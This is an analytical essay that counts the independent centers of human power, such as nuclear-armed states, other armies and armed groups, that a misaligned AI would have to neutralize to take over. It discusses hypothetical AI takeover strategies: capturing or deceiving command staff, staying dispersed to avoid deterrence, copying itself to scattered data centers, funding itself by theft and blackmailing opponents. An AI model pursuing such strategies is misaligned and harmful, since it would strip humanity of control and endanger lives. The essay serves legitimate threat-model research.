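# How many independent centers of human power a disempowering AI would have to neutralize

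## What is being counted, and why the number matters

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems seize control of human civilization against the wishes of the people who built and use them. Writers on the subject usually mean a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most of the debate is about whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would seek power, and less is about the people who would stand in its way. Human power is spread across nuclear-armed states, other armed forces, chip factories, data centers, research communities and remote regions, so an AI could not eliminate it by removing a single government, army or industrial base. Some of these centers could fight an AI, while others could at best outlive its rule and start again.

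One can try to estimate how many independent centers of human power an AI would have to neutralize, and arguments on both sides tend to depend on this number without stating it. A skeptic can point to eight billion people in nearly two hundred countries. Someone more worried can reply that many of those countries rely on the same few suppliers and allies, so the real number is much smaller. The two may also be talking about different outcomes. People's large numbers, their dispersion and their division into many states might each protect their lives, their power, both or neither.

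### Losing lives and losing power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints that "eliminating humanity" can refer to. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilization goes and has no realistic way to regain it, though people could still be healthy and prosperous.

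*Extermination* is the killing of all or nearly all people, and *extinction* is extermination that leaves no one alive. The broader term is useful because the natural comparison is between the reach an AI needs to kill nearly everyone and the reach it needs to take power, and that comparison should not depend on whether a few hundred people survive. *Disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not most people survive.

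Disempowerment would come about through a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing "effectively all power" held by civilizations that began on Earth. The definition excludes cases in which a human group controls the AI, and cases in which the AI gains power by trading with humans and largely keeps its side of the deals. By this demanding definition, an AI that governed most of the world would not yet have taken over if one independent state kept the means to overthrow it.

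The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides the idea further. Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is damage to their ability to build a decent daily life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization, and it is the closest of Bales's terms to disempowerment as this count uses it. A person could be disenfranchised without noticing much change in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead uses "disempowerment" for individual chatbot users whose picture of reality a conversation distorts, or who end up acting against their own values. That concern is real, but it has little bearing on how many centers of power an AI would have to neutralize.

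Sienicki and Sienicki argue that explaining how a disaster could happen is not enough to explain extinction. Populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some would adapt after the institutions around them had gone. An AI able to wreck every major government would still need another way to kill the survivors.

None of this applies to power. Bales observes that an AI could remove humanity as a threat by restricting access to a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments restrict what private citizens may own. It would not need to reach every farming village, because villages do not have those technologies. A dispersed population is therefore hard to exterminate, but it is hard to disempower only if the ability to act is dispersed too. Greenblatt also distinguishes the two outcomes, guessing that extinction would follow only about a quarter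 of takeovers.

Greenblatt reasons that weaker AIs are more likely to kill on a large scale, because they would have more trouble taking over without mass killing. An AI that had won most of the world but still faced a slight threat might kill most people to keep control, or it might spare them because it needed human allies for a while. So a world with many partly effective defenders could be harder to take over but also more dangerous to live in during an attempt.

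### Division as protection and as weakness

People have long asked whether a world of many states is harder to conquer than a unified one. Niccolò Machiavelli addressed the question in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He argued that the Turkish sultan's state would be hard to take but easy to hold, because the sultan ruled through servants whom he appointed and moved at will. The French king lived among old noble families with their own subjects and privileges, so an invader could enter France by winning over a discontented baron but would then have endless trouble from the rest.

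The Spanish campaigns against the Aztecs and the Incas, which began in 1519 and 1532, fit this view of holding a state better than the view of taking one. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook chapter, the two well-organized empires were more open to wholesale takeover than the fragmented Maya, who kept some independence until the end of the seventeenth century, more than 160 years after the Inca capital fell. Centralization did little to keep the Spanish out, because they targeted the rulers. Cortés took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage, and Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an ambush.

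Division also hurt the defenders, because it supplied the invaders with soldiers. The same chapter puts about 1,000 Spaniards and 75,000 native warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, gives between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. By either estimate, at least 98 percent of the attackers were local people, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo, who says he has no expertise as a historian, concludes that a small force with a modest edge in technology and diplomacy can sometimes conquer a large part of the world, and that an AI might do so with advantages that are far from godlike.

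One reader objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox and other Old World infections had killed or weakened much of the population and many of its leaders, the reader argued, whereas in Africa, where people had immunity, Europeans made no comparable conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso, who by 1513 had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without the help of plague or civil war. But Afonso did not topple the empires behind those ports, so his victories fell well short of a takeover.

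A list of kingdoms drawn up in 1518 would have been a poor guide to how much resistance the Spanish would meet, whether diplomacy or disease decided these wars. If diplomacy did, the number of independent powers mattered less than how easily an outsider could turn one against another. If disease did, a single cause weakened many powers at once, and their number gave little protection.

### Three tests for a center

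A *center of human power* is the smallest group or institution that can decide and act on its own to resist an AI or to rebuild after a defeat. Three tests determine whether a group or institution counts.

The first test, capability, is whether a center could stop, reverse or outlast an AI's rule, alone or with other survivors. An army of middling strength passes if it could tip the balance alongside whichever other centers survived. An army that is useful only alongside one particular partner is not counted, because it fails the test of autonomy.

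An institution's capability can only be judged relative to a supposed AI, which limits how useful the count is. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to gain power over people but weak enough to have something to fear from them or to gain from their labor. Below that zone, almost any competent government could deal with the problem, so the number of governments hardly matters. Far above it, no human institution is capable enough to count, so the total is zero however many countries there are. The number of centers is informative for the cases in between. Bales thinks the zone might not exist, because any system able to control people might already be able to ignore them, and in that case counting centers would be of little use.

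A center is autonomous if it would still work after the other centers fell or changed sides. Political scientists have faced a similar question about local government. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2010) describes how Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied American metropolitan areas where dozens of agencies supplied water and policing. They called such arrangements polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centers of decision. Whether those centers actually functioned independently was "an empirical question in particular cases", according to the 1961 paper that introduced the idea. The same is true of armies and factories. A constitution or a treaty can establish that a state is formally independent, but finding out whether its air force could fly without a foreign supplier requires investigation.

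"Changed sides" is a harsher condition than "fell". A collapsed supplier only stops supplying, while one that now works for the AI also knows what its customer has and lacks.

The last test is whether the center can act before the AI's position is secure, meaning that no remaining center could dislodge it. The answer depends on how fast events move. A country that could raise an effective force in five years counts if the AI needs ten years to secure its position, but not if the AI needs six months. A claim about the number of resisting centers is therefore incomplete without a rough timeline.

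The count applies to a contest in which an AI sets out to take power. A high number should not reassure anyone about a slower route to disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), as summarized in *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, argues that humans could lose control of their civilization without any conquest. They would hand over tasks bit by bit until the economy, the state and culture no longer depended on human participation. Each center of power would weaken through its own choices, probably under the same competitive pressure, and there would be no obvious time to resist.

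### The unit is whoever can decide

The count should cover decision-makers rather than the weapons and buildings they use. Thirty air bases under one general staff count as one center, because an AI that controlled or fooled the staff would have neutralized all thirty. A country is often the right unit, but a province with its own food, police and workshops might carry on after the capital had surrendered. Such a province should be counted separately, at least as a place that could rebuild.

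A method for this already exists in the study of legislatures. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, George Tsebelis (2000) counts veto players, the individuals or bodies whose agreement a political system needs before it can change a policy. He starts with the institutions that the constitution names. Where one party or a stable coalition always controls an institution, he replaces it with the party or parties in control. He then removes every player whose preferences lie between those of the others, because such a player would never block anything the others had accepted. He calls this last step absorption. The US constitution names three veto players, the House, the Senate and the president, but if one perfectly disciplined party held all three, Tsebelis would count one. In France, the president adds to the count only when he comes from the camp opposed to the parliamentary majority,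 as Mitterrand did when the right held parliament.

The *nominal count* is the number of centers on paper. The *effective count* treats centers that would fail together as one. Tsebelis merges players with the same preferences, and the arithmetic is similar here, though the usual reason for merging centers is that they share the same needs.

The analogy fails in one respect, because a veto player only has to refuse, while a resisting center has to act. In a legislature, a unanimity rule makes change harder because any member can block it. In an alliance that fights only by unanimous consent, the same rule helps the AI, which needs only one member to hesitate. An alliance of ten states might count as ten centers if each can fight alone, but it is a single, fragile center if none can act without all the others.

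### Why there are two lists

A *resisting center* could stop or reverse an AI's seizure of power while it is under way. A *rebuilding center* could restore human capacity afterward, even if it could not fight during the seizure. Some institutions are both, such as a well-armed country with its own farms and industry.

Adding the lists together would overstate how many opponents an AI has to overcome. An AI that faces two armies and four hundred self-sufficient valleys has to deal with the armies immediately, but it can leave the valleys alone for decades, provided that nobody in them comes near a technology that could threaten it. Rebuilding centers do not make seizing power any harder. They affect whether the loss lasts, which depends on whether the AI's rule ever lapses, through some failure of its own or a conflict with another AI, and on whether anyone is then in a position to use the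 opening.

A resisting center fails the time test if it acts too late. To pass, a rebuilding center has to survive, with its knowledge and tools intact, for as long as the AI stays in charge, and nobody knows how long that would be.

Leaving out the second list would be the opposite mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs more than evidence of severe harm, since a society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later. Someone who claims that an AI could permanently disempower humanity therefore has to explain what happens to every rebuilding center, as well as how the armies lose.

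### Ways to neutralize a center

To *neutralize* a center is to make it unable or unwilling to act. An AI could do this by destroying the center, disabling something it needs, deterring it with threats, deceiving it about what is happening, or capturing it, which covers everything from controlling its leaders to winning them over. These methods differ in how long their effects last and in what protects against them. A center that has only been deterred or deceived is still intact, so it must be counted again once the threat weakens or the truth comes out. Spare equipment protects against destruction but doesn't help if a government has been deceived into believing there is no emergency.

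Captured centers should be counted separately from destroyed ones because they add to the AI's strength. With five centers of equal weight, destroying or capturing one leaves four against the AI, but a captured center also joins its side and is likely to make the next capture easier. This is how 1,000 Spaniards came to have an army of more than 75,000, and why the count can shrink much faster than one at a time.

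Bales points out that humans under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that in a world with several competing AIs, they might ally with some against others. Even systems less capable than the attacking AI could narrow the gap between it and humans. An AI would have to weigh that risk before using force, and might prefer to trade.

Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) holds that an order with many centers can govern itself so long as no single set of decision makers gains dominance over all the decision-making structures. By that standard, disempowerment would be complete only when an AI dominated all of them. An AI that had neutralized most centers and dominated most structures would be close to that point but would not have reached it.

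### Five invented countries

Suppose the world consists of five countries. Arden and Bresk each build, maintain and command their own arsenals, and either could decisively damage an AI's hold on power. Cavell has a capable deterrent, and its leader alone decides whether to use it, but the missiles belong to Arden and would go out of service within weeks without Arden's technicians. Dorn has a large army that relies on Bresk's satellites and software to navigate, communicate and plan. Estry has no armed forces, but it produces its own food, fuel, tools and medicines, while Cavell and Dorn import most of theirs. Suppose also that the AI would need several months to secure its position.

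The nominal count is five governments. The tests sort them like this:

| Country | Capability | Autonomy | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | Can resist | Yes | In time | Resisting center |
| Bresk | Can resist | Yes | In time | Resisting center |
| Cavell | Can resist with Arden's missiles | No, fails with Arden | In time only while Arden stands | Counts with Arden |
| Dorn | Can resist with Bresk's satellites and software | No, fails with Bresk | In time only while Bresk stands | Counts with Bresk |
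| Estry | Can only outlast and rebuild | Yes | Too late to resist | Rebuilding center |

The five governments amount to two resisting centers, Arden and Bresk, and one additional rebuilding center, Estry. Arden and Bresk might also be able to rebuild, but they are already counted.

An AI that wants power in this world must succeed against two countries, Arden and Bresk, and then keep Estry away from anything dangerous. If it captures Arden instead of destroying it, Cavell's missiles sit idle at best, and Bresk and Dorn face both the AI and Arden's arsenal. An AI that wants everyone dead must instead reach the people of all five countries. Estry may be the hardest to wipe out, even though it offered no resistance.

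The result depends on the stipulations, as it would with real countries. If Cavell could keep its missiles working for a year without Arden, it would outlast the contest and the resisting count would rise to three. If Dorn's officers had trained with paper maps and their own radios, its army would fight badly without Bresk but would still fight, and a yes-or-no test cannot record that. Faster events could raise or lower the count. If the AI needed only days, Cavell's missiles would not have time to decay, but the AI might also win before anyone in Arden or Bresk had decided what to do.

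### Common errors in counting

Most bad counts list assets instead of decision-makers. If Arden has 300 missiles at twelve bases under a single leadership, such a count might record twelve centers of power, or 300. Arden should count as one, because deceiving or capturing that leadership would neutralize all the missiles. The extra missiles do make Arden harder to disarm, which matters when judging its capability.

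It is easy to count allies twice, either by listing Cavell separately as if Arden's missiles belonged to it, or by listing an alliance as well as its members. To avoid this, we can ask what each entry could still do the day after its closest partner went over to the AI.

People too often confuse humanity's survival with its hold on power. People in Estry might live through almost anything, which would make human extinction unlikely, but humanity could still lose power to an AI. The reverse mistake is to conclude that an AI could kill everyone just because it could defeat Arden and Bresk.

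## Counting the nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. A list of resisting centers begins with them because each can already do enormous damage. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert. The United States and Russia held about 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads.

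All of these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Several other governments have also become more secretive.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Weapons at sea | Mobile land launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Yes, 13 submarines | Yes |
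| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Yes, 14 submarines | No |
| China | 620 | 34 | Probably, 6 submarines | Yes |
| France | 290 | 280 | Yes, 4 submarines | No |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | Yes, 4 submarines | No |
| India | 190 | 12 | Possibly, on 1 submarine | Yes |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Not yet | Yes |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Possibly, 5 submarines | Unclear |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Not yet | Yes |

The submarine figures cover whole fleets, which always include some boats in maintenance. Mobile launchers are not necessarily armed, either. Most of China's warheads are in storage, as are all of Pakistan's and probably all of Israel's.

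### From nine governments to four independent forces

Each nuclear-armed state counts as one center because one leadership controls all its warheads, whether it has 4,400, like Russia, or 225, like Britain. There are nine such leaderships, so the nominal count is nine.

Some of the nine may not pass the capability and time tests. A weapon that cannot reach anything the AI needs is of little use against it, and Pakistan's longest-range missile in service travels about 2,000 kilometers. Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has made a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. Nearly all the warheads on high alert are American or Russian, though Britain and France have a few and China and India may occasionally have some. Most of the other arsenals would still be in storage if the AI needed only hours to secure its position, but their owners could ready them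 if it needed months and they recognized the emergency.

A stricter count includes only states with a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Other arsenals can still do great harm, but an opponent that struck first might destroy them. States usually protect their weapons by hiding them in submarines or moving them on vehicles. By SIPRI's figures, five states have a credible second-strike force: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

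This count is a judgment, and some cases are close. Britain has only one armed submarine at sea at any time, carrying about 40 warheads. China is included partly because American officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that Chinese submarines may be carrying nuclear weapons on patrol. India may have begun to send out a single submarine with about 12 warheads, and would be a sixth state if those patrols became regular. Pakistan's mobile launchers might well survive an Indian attack, but "credible" here has to mean credible against an AI that may be better at finding things than any existing state.

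A surviving weapon is useless unless somebody can order its launch. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described Britain's solution in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on careers. Each submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. An AI therefore could not disable the force just by removing the government in London. Each submarine is still not a separate center, because its commander would be carrying out a decision the prime minister had already made.

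The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if the national leadership was lost. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automated launch systems can make explicit nuclear threats more credible, because leaders who give up some control over the decision are less able to back down. Their argument is about threats between states. Against an AI, automation would have a serious drawback, because it removes people who might notice that they were receiving false information.

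The strictest count also leaves out any state that relies on another for missiles, missile maintenance or warning of an attack. This removes Britain and leaves the United States, Russia, China and France.

Early-warning capability has a limited effect on which states make the list. American and Russian procedures require two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before leaders authorize a launch, and China is building a similar system with satellites and ground radars. A state needs such a system mainly if it plans to fire before incoming missiles land. French submarines can fire after an attack, so France would stay on the list even without warning satellites.

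Israel, India and Pakistan also assign some of their warheads to foreign-built aircraft. They have missiles of their own, so losing a supplier would weaken their arsenals without disabling them.

### Britain's borrowed missiles

Britain builds its own submarines, and its prime minister decides whether to use the weapons on board, but the missiles are American. According to Kristensen and Korda, Britain has bought the right to 58 Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and they are identical to the ones on American submarines. The US Navy's program to extend the missile's service life also covers the British ones. Britain's current warhead is a modified American design, and its replacement will use an outer shell developed in parallel with one for a new American warhead.

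Suppose first that the United States collapsed. The British submarine on patrol would still have its missiles, crew and letter. British patrols reportedly now last 150 to 200 days, up from 60 to 70 in the 1970s, so Britain would probably remain a separate center in a contest lasting weeks or a few months. Over several years, the missiles would become less reliable because nobody could service them properly, and the British force would eventually fail too. Published figures do not show how long that would take. Britain is therefore a milder case of the invented country Cavell.

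The case is harder if the United States changes sides because an AI has captured its government or navy. Whoever controlled the American missile program would know how the British missiles were built and when they were last serviced, and could stop supporting them at any time. British commentators raised a milder version of this worry in 2025, when they questioned the reliability of the American partnership, citing the unpredictability of the Trump administration.

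An AI that had neutralized the US government would still have to neutralize Britain's, perhaps on the same day. Whether Britain counts as a fifth center or as part of the first depends almost entirely on how long the contest lasts.

### Hosts and protected allies

Several countries host nuclear weapons that they do not own. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, some of these hosts would deliver the bombs with their own aircraft in a war, but the US Air Force has custody of the bombs until then.

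A host government can refuse to let its pilots fly, but it cannot order an attack. It has what Tsebelis calls a veto, but a resisting center also needs the power to act. Adding the hosts to the list would count the American leadership six or seven times. If an AI captured that leadership, no host would have a weapon it could use.

The same reasoning applies to Belarus, whose president said in 2024 that it had received dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. As of January 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence that the warheads were there, but their presence would not change the count. The reasoning also applies to Saudi Arabia, which signed a defense pact with Pakistan in September 2025. Pakistan's defense minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but reportedly also said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact. Either way,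 Pakistan would still decide whether to use its weapons.

Britain and France are a different case because each has its own weapons. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, they agreed that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated" and set up a joint steering group that may align their submarine patrols. Each country's leader still decides separately whether to use its weapons, so they remain two centers. But coordination creates joint plans, and an AI that obtained them would learn about both forces at once.

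### Whether an arsenal can threaten an AI

The count so far is based on the assumption that nuclear weapons would be of some use against an AI. Deterrence works only against an opponent that has something to lose, and only if the deterring state can locate it. Human governments meet both conditions because they have cities, armies and government buildings.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula that shows why both conditions matter. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the defender, D the damage the attacker suffers from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. Attacking becomes worthwhile once the value of winning exceeds

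V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by making the attempt and another 100 if the defender retaliates. If the chance of disarming the defender, π, is 50 percent, the prize must be worth at least 102 units to justify the attempt. If π rises to 90 percent, about 12 units are enough. This is the familiar reason for hiding submarines, which keeps π low.

The formula was written for rival states, but it can also apply to an AI attacker. A second-strike force deters an AI only if it can hit something the AI values. If retaliation cannot hurt the AI, D is zero, and the threshold at even odds drops from 102 to 2, though half of all attempts would still fail.

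The best argument that it can is that AI systems run on chips, and the largest collections of chips are in conspicuous buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this fact and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against unrelated assets. Moving the chips underground would take years and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be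 vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

MAIM is meant to deter governments before any superintelligence exists. It does not depend on nuclear weapons, which would play a role only at the highest level of escalation, if at all. But the physical facts it relies on would still hold after a loss of control. An escaped AI would still need chips and power, and eventually factories to replace worn-out hardware. If it wanted to go on existing, or had plans that required it to, it would have something to lose. It might even be easier to deter than a human leader, since it would be less likely to miscalculate out of anger or pride.

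The case against comes partly from the same paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "unleashed" AI that copies itself to scattered data centers, funds itself with stolen money, and blackmails or manipulates its opponents. Destroying any single target would do little damage to such a system. Many of its copies might be running inside the nuclear-armed states themselves, so those states would have to bomb their own territory to carry out the threat. The paper also describes a slower process in which economies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do intolerable harm, which would deter a government from doing it.

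An AI that worked mainly through people would be even harder to threaten, because it would have no territory and its agents would be officials, employees and voters in ordinary countries. If it did come to control a state, it might not care about the state's population, so the traditional threat to destroy cities might not deter it. Nuclear weapons would also be a poor way to save human institutions, because a general nuclear war would wreck most of those worth saving, even if it probably would not cause extinction.

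The superpowers spent decades working out procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that nothing comparable exists for dealing with AI more advanced than its makers. A deterrent threat works only if the opponent knows what would trigger it. No government has said publicly what an AI would have to do to provoke a nuclear response, or how it would distinguish such an AI from a hostile state using one.

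On balance, nuclear arsenals look useful against an AI that has built a visible industrial base or taken over a country, but nearly useless against one that is still hiding. An AI that understood this would have a reason to stay dispersed until it found a way to deal with the arsenals.

### The debate over hidden forces

One such way would be to make second-strike forces vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries in most respects, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. A misaligned AI that reached only subnuclear dominance might defeat every conventional army and still face all the states with survivable nuclear forces, whereas a strategic monopoly would remove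 those states from the count together.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, February 2026) notes that three NATO countries and Russia all rely on their submarines being hard to find. These four states have separate governments, crews and shipyards, but a single advance in undersea sensing could expose all their submarines, so this debate matters for the count.

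In a thought experiment, the OpenAI paper supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of improvement at the old pace. The United States plans to build at least twelve Columbia-class submarines and keep them in service until late in the century. Before the twelfth boat first deployed, sensing would already have passed the level expected at the end of the class's planned life. Pruet and colleagues do not predict this, and they stress how uncertain the effect of AI on science remains. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) likewise says that if science speeds up appreciably, states may be unable to modify their deterrent forces fast enough to stay ahead of new threats.

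Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also worry that AI could locate hidden weapons. They add that autonomous weapons might disable command systems too quickly for anyone to respond, and that AI advice to commanders might make major wars more likely.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If AI automated most of the engineering work in military hardware, a country with a large AI lead could cut its costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, while a lagging rival's costs would stay the same. Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. Defense is uneconomical at those prices but would become economical if the interceptor cost $100,000. However, that would require a hundredfold reduction.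 The tenfold reduction Pimpale forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, which would help the leading country but would not be decisive.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani argued the other side in their interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at once. A single submarine can carry scores of warheads, so missing one would probably rule out any meaningful victory. Defenders can add doubt cheaply, with decoys for example, without matching the attacker's technology. The attacker could also never rehearse the operation, so it would have to stake everything on an untested system. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

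They were also doubtful about missile defense. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, though not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even with Pimpale's tenfold saving, the system would cost $350 billion for protection against one of the smallest nuclear forces in the world.

The two sides disagree more about the speed of AI progress than about physics. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that "windows of vulnerability" might open if AI advanced faster than states could adapt. They worry especially about better analysis of existing intelligence, because a rival might not notice it but would see a new network of sensors or interceptors being built. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. It was at times better than most people realize,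 though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Their reassurance may apply less to a misaligned AI, because some of it rests on human restraint. A president might not believe a machine that claimed to know where every Chinese warhead was, and might be unwilling to kill millions of people even if the claim were true. An AI acting for itself would not answer to voters and might have no scruples. It would still have to find everything at once, and it could not rehearse.

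Nuclear strategists also disagree about how much an attacker gains by destroying only part of an arsenal. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent achieves little, because the remainder could still devastate the attacker, but American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. For an AI, the gain would depend on how widely its hardware was spread. A handful of surviving warheads could cripple a system that relied on a few large sites, but might hardly affect one running in thousands of places.

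### People in the chain of command

An AI would not need to find any submarines if it could deceive or capture the people who command them. This would be much easier if states had already handed nuclear decisions to software. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, but that it is assumed to serve mainly in support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, with little part in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis.

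That is mildly reassuring, but it rests on an assumption, because these systems are highly secret. AI can also do harm in a support role. An AI that monitored the condition of a missile force could mislead its operators about whether the missiles worked, and if several militaries bought such tools from one supplier, the same fault could affect them all. Even so, as long as people make the decision to launch, an AI has to fool or win over a separate group of them in each country. That is a real obstacle in Pakistan and Israel as much as in the United States.

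### A low and a high count

The low count of nuclear-armed centers of resistance is zero. It assumes either that the AI has nothing these weapons could usefully threaten, because it is spread across many countries or works through people, or that it has gained a strategic monopoly and can disarm every state. The nine nuclear-armed governments could still oppose the AI by other means.

The high count is nine, based on the assumptions that the AI depends on fixed hardware within range of every arsenal, that the smaller forces survive long enough for their owners to use them, and that Britain's missiles remain usable until the contest ends.

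For an AI that has a visible base and no strategic monopoly, the most defensible count is four: the United States, Russia, China and France. Britain is a fifth if the contest ends within a few months.

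## Counting other armed forces

Most of the world's militaries have no nuclear weapons. The United Nations has 193 member states, and roughly 170 of them have armed forces. The number is approximate because people disagree about what counts as an army. Iceland belongs to NATO and has a coast guard but no army. Barbey (2015), in *Countries without Armies*, applied legal and factual criteria and found 26 states without one, while Forces News, a British military news service, counts at least 22. The difference hardly affects a count of resisting centers, because none of the disputed states has a sizable force.

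### Soldiers and money

Estimates of the world's active military personnel generally fall between 20 and 30 million, depending mostly on how many paramilitary police and border guards they include. China has the largest force, with just over 2 million people. Our World in Data's *Armed forces personnel* (2025) uses figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. These cover everyone on active duty, plus paramilitary forces whose training and equipment suggest that they could support or replace regular troops. They exclude reservists, so they understate the forces of countries such as Finland and Switzerland, which plan to call up most of their soldiers in an emergency. Many of those soldiers would arrive too late for a contest lasting days, though they would matter in one lasting months.

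Spending is a better guide to capability than headcount, and a few states account for most of it. SIPRI (2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion. The United States spent a third of this, and the United States, China and Russia together spent 51 percent. The top 15 spenders accounted for 80 percent and the top 40 for 94 percent. About 130 other militaries spent the remaining 6 percent.

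The IISS gives a lower total, $2.63 trillion, according to Forces News' *Rising tensions drive global defence spending to record $2.63 trillion*. It lists China's budget as $251 billion, while SIPRI estimates $336 billion, so the exact amounts are less reliable than the general pattern. SIPRI also has no usable 2025 figures for a dozen countries, including North Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It converts budgets at market exchange rates, although a dollar pays for more soldiers in Vietnam than in Norway, and it records military aid as spending by the donor, which makes Ukraine look weaker than it is. A yearly budget also doesn't show what weapons a country already owns or whether its troops have fought.

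### Armed groups

Some armed forces do not belong to any state. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which negotiates with all sides in wars to reach civilians, identified 383 armed groups in more than 60 countries (*204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups*, 2025). It counted any non-state group able to cause violence of humanitarian concern. Only about 130 of the 383 are legally parties to an armed conflict.

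The total was above 450 a year earlier. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, attributes the drop mainly to changes in method, the ICRC's reduced capacity and mergers between groups, not to a decline in conflict. The survey relies on what ICRC delegations know, so it probably misses groups in places where they do not work. It also treats civilian hacker groups separately. Dozens of these groups, possibly more than 100, take part in current wars.

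Around 90 percent of the armed groups use infantry weapons and explosives. About a third have combat vehicles such as tanks, and 12 percent have drones or other aerial weapons. Ninety-two groups fully control some territory, and another 138 contest it. Four in five of these groups have held or contested territory for at least four years, often against governments with far more money and equipment. They are evidently hard to eliminate, but their ability to outlast an enemy is little evidence that they could stop one.

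A militia armed with rifles and mortars could make a province ungovernable without threatening an AI whose hardware was on another continent, so none of the 383 groups counts as a resisting center here. This judgment could be wrong about a few of the best-equipped groups, particularly if the AI relied on a facility or shipping route near them. Most groups that govern territory would have little to build on if they tried to help rebuild, since only 15 percent of those in the survey provide health care and 9 percent public utilities.

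### Allies and suppliers

Larger militaries are more likely to pass the capability test, but many would struggle to pass the autonomy test because they have organized themselves around a stronger partner.

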